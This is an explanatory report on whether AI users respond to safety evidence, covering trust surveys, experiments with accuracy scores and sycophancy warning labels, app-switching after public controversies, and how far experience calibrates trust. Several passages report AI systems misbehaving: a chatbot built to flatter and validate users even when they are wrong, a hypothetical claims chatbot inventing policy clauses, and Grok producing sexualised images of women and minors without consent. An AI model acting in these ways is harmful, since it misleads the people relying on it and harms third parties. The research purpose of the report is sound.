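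If the same thing happens with AI, a developer could lower perceived risk without making its product any safer. Suppose an update makes the claims handler's chatbot faster and its letters better written, but it still invents clauses as often as before. She may like it more and worry about it less. Her answer that the benefits outweigh the risks would then partly reflect how much she likes it. Perceived risk in acceptance surveys would also partly result from perceived usefulness, so even its weak correlation with intention to use AI might overstate how much people respond to danger.

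How far this happens with AI is uncertain. Finucane and colleagues studied other technologies, and their participants were judging from a text, not from months of use. Recent polls also don't fit a simple version in which useful products gradually calm people down:

- In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, while the share of people worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 per cent.
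- Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac University found a rise from 44 to 55 per cent in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.
- Daily use of chatbots among American adults rose from 6 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2026, according to AP-NORC (2026), but 52 per cent expected AI to do society more harm than good over the next decade and only 14 per cent expected the opposite.

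The heuristic could still affect individual users, since news about job losses can make someone more worried about AI in general even as she grows more comfortable with her own chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people as they start using a system, and ask them about that system separately from AI in general.

### Could distrustful users be acting sensibly?

Using something one doesn't fully trust is reasonable if its mistakes do little damage. In Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, 923 Swiss adults said how they would divide 17 tasks between a human and an AI, from 0 for entirely human to 100 for entirely AI. They also rated how risky errors would be and how objective each task was, on the same kind of scale. These are some of the average ratings:

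| Task | Preferred share for AI | Risk if it errs | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 40 | 59 |
| Programming software | 62 | 52 | 62 |
| Planning a financial investment | 48 | 63 | 53 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 72 | 65 |
| Selecting a candidate for a job | 26 | 53 | 52 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 71 | 63 |

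People wanted less AI in tasks where they thought errors were riskier and more in tasks they thought were objective. Together, their ratings of risk and objectivity accounted for half of the variation between tasks in how much AI they wanted. Risk alone did not explain their preferences, since they rated composing a song the least risky task and still wanted a human to do most of it.

A person can distrust AI in general and still use it every day for low-stakes tasks such as looking things up. Americans' use of AI roughly fits this pattern. Quinnipiac University found that 51 per cent had used it to research a topic and 28 per cent to write something, but only 15 per cent for personal advice and 5 per cent for companionship. Low stakes don't explain all of this use, though, because 20 per cent had asked AI for medical advice.

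People can also reasonably use a system they don't trust if they check its answers. Developers can do this easily by running a program to see whether it works, which may be why so many of them use tools whose accuracy they distrust. Checking still takes work, however. According to ADTmag, 66 per cent complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45 per cent said that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

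Many other workers don't check consistently. Gillespie and colleagues found that 66 per cent of employees who use AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, 24 per cent rarely and 42 per cent at least sometimes. The claims handler who sends a letter unread on a busy afternoon is therefore fairly typical. Fifty-six per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures don't show whether people rely on AI less where it is less reliable, and so check the answers that most need it.

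People might also use AI they don't trust because their employers insist on it, but compulsion seems to explain only a small part of the pattern. Gillespie and colleagues found that 59 per cent of people used AI at least every few months for personal purposes, where no employer could require it. Among employees who used AI at work, 70 per cent chose free public tools, while 42 per cent used tools their employer provided. Where an organisation had banned generative AI, 67 per cent of employees who used AI admitted to breaking the rules on it. A softer kind of pressure was more common, since 48 per cent worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, which is close to the fear of missing out that Kreps and colleagues describe.

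Finally, people may trust the answers but not the companies that supply them. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 65 per cent had faith in the technical ability of AI systems, but only 52 per cent thought them safe and ethical. Quinnipiac University found that 47 per cent of Americans believed the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, against 5 per cent who believed they did. A user could hold that view, worry about her data, and still believe an AI summary. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Quinnipiac and Stack Overflow both asked about trust in the information itself and still found it low.

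Michel and Siegrist found a related split between competence and intentions. People who thought AI was fair, trustworthy and able to judge its own decisions wanted it to do more. But believing that AI could intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice had no significant effect on how much people wanted it involved. If this holds for actual use, a person could suspect a system of bad intentions and keep using it because it does the job well. However, the study measured preferences only once, and many respondents may have found the idea of an AI with intentions too abstract to affect how they would want a weather forecast made.

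### Whom does worry keep away?

Most people who stay away from AI at work do so because they see no use for it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 27 per cent of employees never used it, and asked them why. Of these, 58 per cent said the tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, and 12 per cent said they didn't trust them. Distrust therefore kept away only about 3 per cent of all employees, although it was a more common reason in some rich countries, including the United States and Australia.

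Worry about AI seems to affect women's use of it more than men's. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed two waves of a British government survey from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents. It found that 20.9 per cent of men and 15.5 per cent of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week, a gap of about 5 percentage points. The gap was 16.8 points among people concerned about AI's effect on mental health, and it was widest, at 45.7 points, among those who also understood AI well.

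The 45.7-point gap means that at least 45.7 per cent of the men in that group used AI every week, more than twice the rate for men overall. Many of them therefore used it regularly despite their fears for other people's mental health. The group may have been small, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

Stephany and Duszynski also trained models to predict who used AI frequently, from age, education, occupation, digital skills and a score for concern about mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs. Among adults aged 18 to 35, the score was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. The models were better than guessing but not very accurate. A separate analysis compared similar young people in 2023 and 2024. Among women, 14 per cent used AI frequently in 2023, compared with 34 per cent of those in 2024 who were more optimistic about AI's effect on society.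 The corresponding rise for men, from 22 to 38 per cent, could have been due to chance.

These results are correlations, and the survey questioned different people each year. Women who don't use AI may also have had less opportunity to lose their fears. But the pattern is good evidence that safety concerns sometimes affect adoption. It also complicates the finding by Li and colleagues that people were no less accepting of AI for tasks that could harm others, because most of the concerns in the British survey were about harm to society, and they were still associated with lower use among women.

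Developers could easily miss users who distrust the AI they use. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analysed 17,012 app-store reviews of six AI apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The most negative topics were advertisements, login problems, unreliable servers and subscription prices. The study's software was poor at recognising comments about trust and privacy, so it probably missed some. App reviews, like surveys of existing users, also leave out people who were too worried to install the app.

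## Does evidence about safety change which AI people choose?

Researchers have run experiments that give some people more information about each system than others, because surveys can't show whether the claims handler would switch to a safer chatbot if she saw evidence about it. The results also matter to developers. If people switch products once they can compare test results, a developer that tests carefully can win users by publishing what it finds, but otherwise testing mostly takes up its time.

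In the experiments so far, people made good use of a simple score they saw while choosing, but warnings about a chatbot they were already talking to had small effects. None of these experiments gave people the results of a real safety test, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether such results would change which AI people choose.

### A simulated market for AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built an artificial market based on the "market for lemons", an idea from economics. Lemons are products with hidden defects. Buyers who can't tell them from good products will pay only an average price, so sellers of good products gradually leave and the proportion of lemons rises.

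The team recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks. They had to judge whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, whether a lender should approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. In each round they could decide for themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems to decide for them. A correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents, whether the participant or the AI made it. Participants then learned whether the answer was right and got ten new systems, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

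Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 15 per cent. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would get 50 to 60 per cent right. Some participants faced three poor systems in every ten, some six and some nine, and the researchers did not tell them how many. The groups also differed in what they could read about each system:

- With no disclosure, they saw only its name.
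- With partial disclosure, they saw its accuracy score.
- With full disclosure, they saw its accuracy score and the quality of the data behind it. Only one group of 30 people, who faced nine poor systems in every ten, had this much information.

The accuracy score only partly distinguished good systems from poor ones. A low score always meant a poor system, but a third of the poor systems scored high, just as a real product can do well in tests and badly on new cases. When six of the ten systems were poor, the high scorers were the four good systems and two of the poor ones. Choosing at random among these high scorers would give the right answer about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when choosing among all ten. When nine were poor, only one in four high scorers was good, and people were better off deciding for themselves.

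| Poor systems out of ten | Decisions handed to an AI, with or without scores | Fall in the odds of picking a poor system when people saw scores | Extra correct answers per ten when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 60% | 91% | 1.2 |
| Six | 48% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Nine | 33% | 55% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

People who saw the scores handed decisions to AI about as often as people who didn't, but they chose better systems. If real users behave the same way, publishing scores would lead them to switch products without changing how much they use AI overall. Switching alone would be enough to reward developers whose systems score well.

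Full disclosure had a larger effect. People who could see both measures almost always avoided the poor systems, and they delegated more often than people who faced the same nine poor systems without any information. But they delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, although the information showed them that one system in each set of ten was right 90 per cent of the time. The group had only 30 people, so the exact share is uncertain. Their reluctance to delegate cost them 147 coins on average, or about half a dollar. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted the AI.

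"Quality" in this experiment meant accuracy and data quality, not safety. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that it left out robustness, fairness and alignment with human values. A misread photograph of a tumour cost the participant 10 cents but harmed no patient. The accuracy score was also evidence of usefulness, because a more accurate system earned its user more money. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a score to serve their own interests, but not that they would use one that measured harm to others.

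Evidence from older markets is more encouraging. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades drew diners to better-graded restaurants and published ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined. But hygiene grades are easy to read, and diners who use them protect themselves. Most of this research also concerns products that are simpler to regulate than AI.

### What people say they would pay for

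Researchers have also asked people to choose between invented assistants, as in the conjoint method that Kreps and colleagues used for their scenarios. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes an experiment in which 833 Japanese adults chose between assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use. Transparency had the largest effect, ahead of user satisfaction, the measure of performance. Yet the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, said that cost remained a strong factor and that transparency was still a secondary concern for many consumers. In a similar experiment in Germany, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) found that people valued an assistant that could explain itself, but that small costs cancelled its appeal.

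Transparency is a poor stand-in for safety, because an assistant could clearly explain how it arrived at dangerous advice. Researchers have tended to leave safety itself out of these experiments. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned one of the largest, with about 5,000 US adults and 50,000 choices. They listed provider type, performance, access conditions and monthly fees as the features.

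Privacy is the closest thing to safety that researchers have put a dollar value on. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants chose between hypothetical subscription plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop people from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. They did not actually pay for these plans, however, and only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

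In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people shop on an imaginary website for real money. A standard basket of products earned 20 coins and one personalised by an AI earned 35, but people had to share data about themselves to get the personalised basket. That data might then leak to a seller, who would charge them 30 coins more for a later purchase. A comparison group faced the same chance of the same extra charge, but from a random draw instead of a leak, so any difference between the groups came from people's dislike of the leak itself and not from its cost.

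When participants knew that the chance was exactly 30 per cent, about half chose the AI, whether they faced a leak or a random charge. When they knew only that it was somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent, the threat of a leak did put people off:

| What people faced when the chance was vague | Share who chose the AI |
|---|---|
| A random charge | 56% |
| A leak of their answers about risk, patience and generosity | 42% |
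| A leak of their age, gender and income | 34% |

People therefore seem to have found a vague danger worse than a known, fairly high one. This gives developers some reason to publish exact figures on their products' failures, at least where users would otherwise imagine something worse.

The participants also bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round, under rules that made it sensible to bid what the label was worth to them. Those who had chosen the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. The AI added only 15 coins to the value of the basket, so no one should have bid more than that. Erlei and colleagues interpret these bids as strong demand for labels that disclose how safely a system handles data.

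These bids are limited evidence of a concern for privacy. The comparison group, which faced no risk of a leak, bid about as much to avoid the random charge, so most of the bid had little to do with privacy. Bids could also range from 0 to 30 coins, and people who are unsure of a value often choose one near the middle of the range. Better evidence came after the researchers revealed whose data had leaked. Those people raised their bids by about 3 coins, while people who had lost the random draw barely changed theirs.

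### Do warnings put people off a chatbot they are using?

A label can also warn people about a fault in the system they are using. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable.

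One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the conversation throughout. The mildest version said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also said that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first label, which told people that the chatbot was AI, had no detectable effect on any outcome. The second label lowered people's stated likelihood of returning to the chatbot by 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the third lowered it by 0.11. A drop of 0.15 would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. The second and third labels also reduced trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective.

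The labels did not reliably change how far the chatbot influenced people. Those who saw the warnings were about as likely as everyone else to believe they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that the smallest effect that mattered was 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the margin of error for people's belief that they were right extended to 0.19 for the second label and 0.20 for the third.

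They suggest several reasons why the warnings did so little. The chatbot made people feel understood, and the labels did not change that feeling. People may also assume that a general warning applies to others, since few of us think we fall for flattery. These participants also had no rival chatbot to turn to. A warning on one product gives users a reason to leave it, but they need a comparison to know which product to choose instead.

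Warnings may change how people read an AI's answers more than which product they use. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested risk prompts that appeared while people were using chatbots. Participants came to see the answers as less consistently correct and examined them more closely, but their overall trust in chatbots stayed largely the same.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people a text that described AI with one of those two words, then asked them about driver-assistance systems. The choice of word also made no significant difference to how useful people thought the systems were or whether they intended to use them. Those who read "trustworthy" rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, although they had learned nothing about its record. Every participant read one of the two words, so the study can't show how either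 label compares with no label.

### What users did after public controversies

Usage data are less artificial than experiments but harder to interpret, because many things change in a market at once. The best-documented case began at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, declined one. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported estimates by the app-data firm Sensor Tower that on 28 February Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude went to the top of the US Apple App Store, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

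The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, but were still only 2 per cent below the previous week. Uninstalls were still up 413 per cent year on year in March and 132 per cent in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), though part of that rise may reflect ChatGPT having more users. In May, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon*, ChatGPT's share of the world market was 46.4 per cent, below half for the first time, but it still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, had 27.7 per cent of the market.

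Some of the people who tried Claude stayed. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reported that Claude's churn, the proportion of users who stop using an app, had fallen by 20 percentage points to 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for ChatGPT. Many of the newcomers probably kept both apps. The research firm Apptopia reported in July, in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), that people who downloaded a second chatbot usually went on to spend more time in the first one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

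This dispute was about values, and it revealed nothing new about how often either chatbot gives harmful answers. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted that some people who left ChatGPT also cited a political donation by OpenAI's president. The episode still shows that switching chatbots is easy and that some people will do it for reasons other than usefulness.

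The case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is closer to a safety failure. Around the start of 2026, users had it produce many sexualised images of women and minors without their consent, which drew the attention of regulators in several countries. Kantrowitz (2026) observed that downloads surged as the news broke. Sherwood News' *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* reported that it rose from 44th to fourth place in Apple's store within weeks, while three US senators were asking Apple and Google to remove it. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) put its share of the US market at 17.8 per cent in January, up from 14 per cent in December.

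People may have learned from the publicity about a feature that some of them wanted, or simply been reminded that Grok existed. Apptopia found that Grok's daily users in the US fell by 28.2 per cent after April, but this decline came months after the scandal, so it is weak evidence of a delayed reaction. The images mostly harmed people who did not use the app, so most users had no reason to leave for their own protection.

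The assistant people trust most can also differ from the one they use most without any scandal. In Zou's June survey, Claude ranked higher for trust among 59 per cent of the people who ranked both it and ChatGPT, and among 66 per cent of those who ranked both it and Gemini. But only 7 per cent of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for Gemini. Lack of awareness explains only part of this gap, since 79 per cent had heard of Claude and 34 per cent had used it in the past month. About one in five of those recent users made it their main assistant, compared with about two in three recent ChatGPT users.

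People seem to choose an assistant partly by the job they want done. Claude's share of coding tasks was 33 per cent, close to ChatGPT's 39 per cent. The trust rankings also come from people who chose to try Claude, and they measure belief rather than demonstrated safety. Among AI users who knew of Claude, 76 per cent of those who used it put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't. Using Claude may have built that trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

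### Do people not see the evidence, not understand it, or not care?

Many users do not know basic facts about how their assistant treats them. Zou found that more than 80 per cent were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. People who did know had adopted 0.34 more of five possible protective measures, such as using temporary chats or deleting their history. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more measures. Zou concludes that users lack information rather than interest. That may go too far, because people who want to protect their data have more reason to look up the policy.

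Other users see safety information but can't judge it. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who use generative AI. The participants often found companies' statements about security and privacy incomplete or hard to believe, and these statements rarely influenced which tool they first chose. Fourteen named popularity as the main factor, and ten of them took it as a sign of better protection. Participants also asked for independent evaluations, which suggests they wanted a better guide than popularity.

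Even people who clearly prefer safe AI find it hard to act on that preference when their only evidence is the answer on the screen. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said what mattered to them in an AI's responses and then rated a total of 29,347 responses. On average, they rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100, below helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency but above creativity. Their ratings of the responses were linked to length, formatting and the wording of refusals at least as strongly as to text measures designed to capture the qualities they had said they wanted.

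People who cared more about a particular quality tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on the text measure for it. The measures may have been crude, but people probably also judge a quality such as safety by a general impression. If so, a developer that improved the impression without improving the system would get much of the credit.

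It is harder to show that people don't care about safety than that they don't know about it. Some evidence suggests that people do care, because several of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed avoided using AI for high-stakes purposes when they were unsure about its security, and some gave up a tool altogether. The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues also suggests that understanding matters a great deal. When participants saw only accuracy scores in a market where nine in ten systems were poor, they picked poor systems 55 percentage points more often than they needed to. When they had complete and readable information about the same market, they almost stopped making this mistake.

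However, those participants had their own earnings at stake. The claims handler would probably change chatbots if she saw that another one made half as many mistakes in her letters, because she has to correct them. She might well ignore a score for how often each chatbot causes a policyholder to lose a valid claim, even if she understood it, unless she had to handle the complaints. Grok's growth during the scandal over its images suggests that many people would also ignore evidence that a chatbot harms others.

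## Does using an AI system teach people how far to trust it?

Few people will read a safety test of their chatbot, but every user sees how it behaves. If using a system soon taught people where it fails, and so how far to rely on it, an early release would do less harm. Experience seems to teach people about mistakes that are frequent, quick to appear and easy to see, but it is a poor guide to rare or hidden ones. The most serious mistakes are probably rare or hidden, since few people would keep using a system that often and obviously harmed them.

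### How to measure trust calibration

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe two errors, misuse (relying on automation inappropriately) and disuse (rejecting automation that can do the job). AI researchers usually call these over-reliance and under-reliance.

Suppose the claims handler asks an AI whether the policy covers each of 100 claims, and 80 of its yes-or-no answers are right. She accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, which is 92 per cent of all the answers. She catches only four of the 20 errors and overrules four right answers, so she makes 80 correct decisions, as many as if she had accepted every answer without reading it.

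| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claims handler | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Someone who accepts 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Someone who spots every error | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100 |

Comparing how often people accept answers with how often the system is right can therefore mislead. Someone who accepts 80 of 100 answers at random matches the system's 80 per cent accuracy just as well as someone who spots every error, but makes about 32 mistakes. A better measure compares how often people follow right answers with how often they follow wrong ones. The claims handler follows 95 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, so she is only slightly able to tell them apart.

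People did no better in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 per cent, so they followed 72 per cent of the right answers and 61 per cent of the wrong ones. If each question had one right answer, they were correct at most 64 per cent of the time, and would have scored 75 per cent by always agreeing with the AI. Giving some participants more detailed advice or written explanations changed how often they followed the AI, but not how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones.

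### Which mistakes do people learn from?

If the chatbot misspells a customer's name in a letter, the claims handler sees it at once, and if this happens every week she will start checking names. If it invents an exclusion clause, she may hear about it months later from an angry policyholder, after she has forgotten whether the chatbot drafted the letter. If the policyholder believes the letter and gives up, the handler will never hear about the error.

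Programmers have an advantage because they can run their code, but even they may miss code that runs and does the wrong thing. People may also look for the wrong signs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research showing that people pay more attention to whether a chatbot's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. A system that makes the same mistake every time could seem more reliable than one that is usually right but sometimes contradicts itself.

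Quick feedback doesn't guarantee learning either, since Erlei and colleagues found only small learning effects in their simulated market, despite feedback after every round.

Rare failures are harder still to learn from, and some arithmetic shows why. Let p be the chance that a system fails in a single use, so the chance that the use goes well is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, the chance that all of n uses go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one failure is therefore:

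1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, about nine in ten people who use it four times every working day will see no failure in a year (roughly 1,000 uses). A user would need almost seven years at that rate to have an even chance of seeing one. Yet if people use the system 100 million times a day, it fails 10,000 times a day.

A clean record is also weak evidence of how rare the failures are. If the system failed ten times as often, once in 1,000 uses, 37 per cent of people would still get through 1,000 uses without a failure. The formula holds only if people recognise every failure they meet. If she notices only a fifth of them, as in the example of the 100 claims, her chance of noticing at least one in a year falls from about 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

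In practice, failures are unlikely to be spread evenly. If a chatbot did well on recipes but badly on drug doses, most users would never see it fail and a few would see it fail repeatedly. The majority's good experience would be no guide for someone with an unusual question. The developer can look at far more uses than any one person can, but it still has to recognise the failures among them. An A/B test, in which a random group of users tries a new version, can also miss rare failures.

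### What employees learned from Copilot

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) reports on an eight-week pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, at North Carolina's transport department. It analyses answers from 124 employees, who rated similar statements before they had access and again in the final week. Most had rarely or never used Copilot before the pilot.

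The perceived usefulness of Copilot fell from 3.85 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. Trust rose from 3.20 to 3.24 and intention to use Copilot from 3.80 to 3.88, but both changes could be chance. Under the technology acceptance model, intention should have fallen along with usefulness. Perhaps the staff had expected too much but still found Copilot useful enough to keep.

Employees did learn which jobs the AI system suited. Among those whose overall attitude held steady or improved, 71 per cent had expected to use it for data and charts, but only 44 per cent reported doing so. Among those whose attitude worsened, the share fell from 86 to 38 per cent. Use for summarising documents came much closer to expectations. This roughly fits the idea that people learn from visible faults, since a broken chart is easier to notice than a summary that leaves out an important point.

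The average for trust masks changes in both directions. Trust fell from 4.22 to 3.53 among the 19 employees who had started out most enthusiastic, and rose from 2.61 to 2.84 among the 35 most sceptical. Both groups may have been correcting mistaken expectations. But people who give unusually high or low ratings once tend to give ratings closer to the average the next time, even if nothing has changed, so some of this movement would probably have happened without Copilot.

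Worries about accuracy also became less common, falling from 76 to 46 per cent among employees whose attitude held steady or improved. Their trust may have become better calibrated because Copilot proved accurate, or they may have missed its mistakes. Shoghli and colleagues can't tell which, because they asked people for their opinions and did not measure Copilot's errors or how often staff checked its work. They also can't separate the effect of using Copilot from that of training, which ran throughout the pilot.

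The pilot was also poorly suited to discovering serious failures. The department told staff to avoid confidential material and to review everything Copilot wrote. Even an employee who used it ten times every working day would have used it only 400 times, and would have had a 4 per cent chance of encountering a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses.

### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

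METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that people can misjudge even how useful AI is to them, which should be easier to judge than safety because they can watch their own work getting done. In its trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

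Before the trial, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. The trial included so few programmers that the slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent.

The programmers were careful users. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the time it actually took. But a programmer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way, so a mistaken belief about speed is hard to correct, however many tasks she completes. Becker and colleagues also found no clear sign that programmers got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used. Some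 said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt quicker.

The slowdown itself is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time and the new ones 4 per cent less, though either result could be due to chance. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

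People work faster still with newer models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace at which Anthropic improves its models has roughly doubled, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

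Many programmers who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI made them faster would therefore be right to believe it today, but because the tools improved, not because experience taught them to judge the tools better.

### Following wrong answers and rejecting right ones

People can also lose too much trust in a system after a single mistake. Some, like the office staff with the fraud-screening program, abandon a system after seeing it err, even though it still does better than they would alone. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is much more accurate than humans.

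When failures are rare, the same system could lead some people to rely on it too much and others to avoid it. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, most people who have used it 1,000 times will have seen no failures and may conclude that it never fails. Nearly all the others will have seen exactly one, which makes the failure rate look ten times higher than it is.

Under-reliance can also cause more errors than over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants went wrong in 20.8 per cent of trials by overriding correct advice, and in 15.3 per cent by following incorrect advice. Developers would therefore be wrong to aim only at making users more suspicious.

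Experiments with bad advice show the opposite danger. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts from a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. Depending on the group, the AI was right 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

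People who didn't know that their AI was right only 20 per cent of the time did worse after seeing its guesses than they had alone. They had expected it to be more accurate. People who knew its accuracy relied on it less and didn't do worse. Telling people the accuracy of the AI that was right 60 per cent of the time made little difference, because they had already assumed it was about that good. Each person judged only five transcripts, so the experiment shows what people expect of an AI at first, not what they would learn from using one for months.

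Having access to AI may also make people less likely to look for its errors. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment in which people who had access to AI while answering medical questions checked facts less and performed worse. People who check less find fewer mistakes, so they have less reason to check more.

### Can people learn calibration some other way?

If use alone doesn't teach people how far to trust a system, telling them how accurate it is might. The television experiment shows that a single accuracy figure can be enough to stop people relying on a bad adviser. But an average doesn't show which answers are wrong, so the claims handler could know that her AI is right 80 per cent of the time and still not know which 20 claims to recheck.

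Courses in AI literacy might teach people what to look for, though the evidence is thin. The North Carolina staff had to complete an hour or two of training on how the technology works, how to write prompts and how to protect data before they received Copilot. Their trust was almost the same afterwards, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have done nothing or may have offset some effect of use. Training could even do harm if it made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. A good test would therefore measure how often trainees follow wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one similar experiment, in which researchers trained people to write prompts and measured how far they relied on AI for tasks beyond its abilities.

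Knowing the research may help a little. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, they typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its employees knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth. But they may have adjusted too far, or AI may help less with the work they do. Nobody measured how much more valuable anyone's work had become.

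### What can a developer infer from wide use?

Suppose a developer's records show that users accept 92 per cent of its chatbot's answers. The chatbot might be right 92 per cent of the time, with users who catch every error. Or it might be right 60 per cent of the time, with users who, like the claims handler, miss four errors in five. The records would be the same either way, and a low rate of complaints wouldn't show which was true, because people can't complain about mistakes they haven't noticed.

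Wide use of an AI system does not show that people trust it too much. Many users may be checking its answers or using it only where a mistake would do little harm, and some may be ignoring good advice because they once saw it make an error. The programmers in METR's first trial mostly kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down, but they also rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions.

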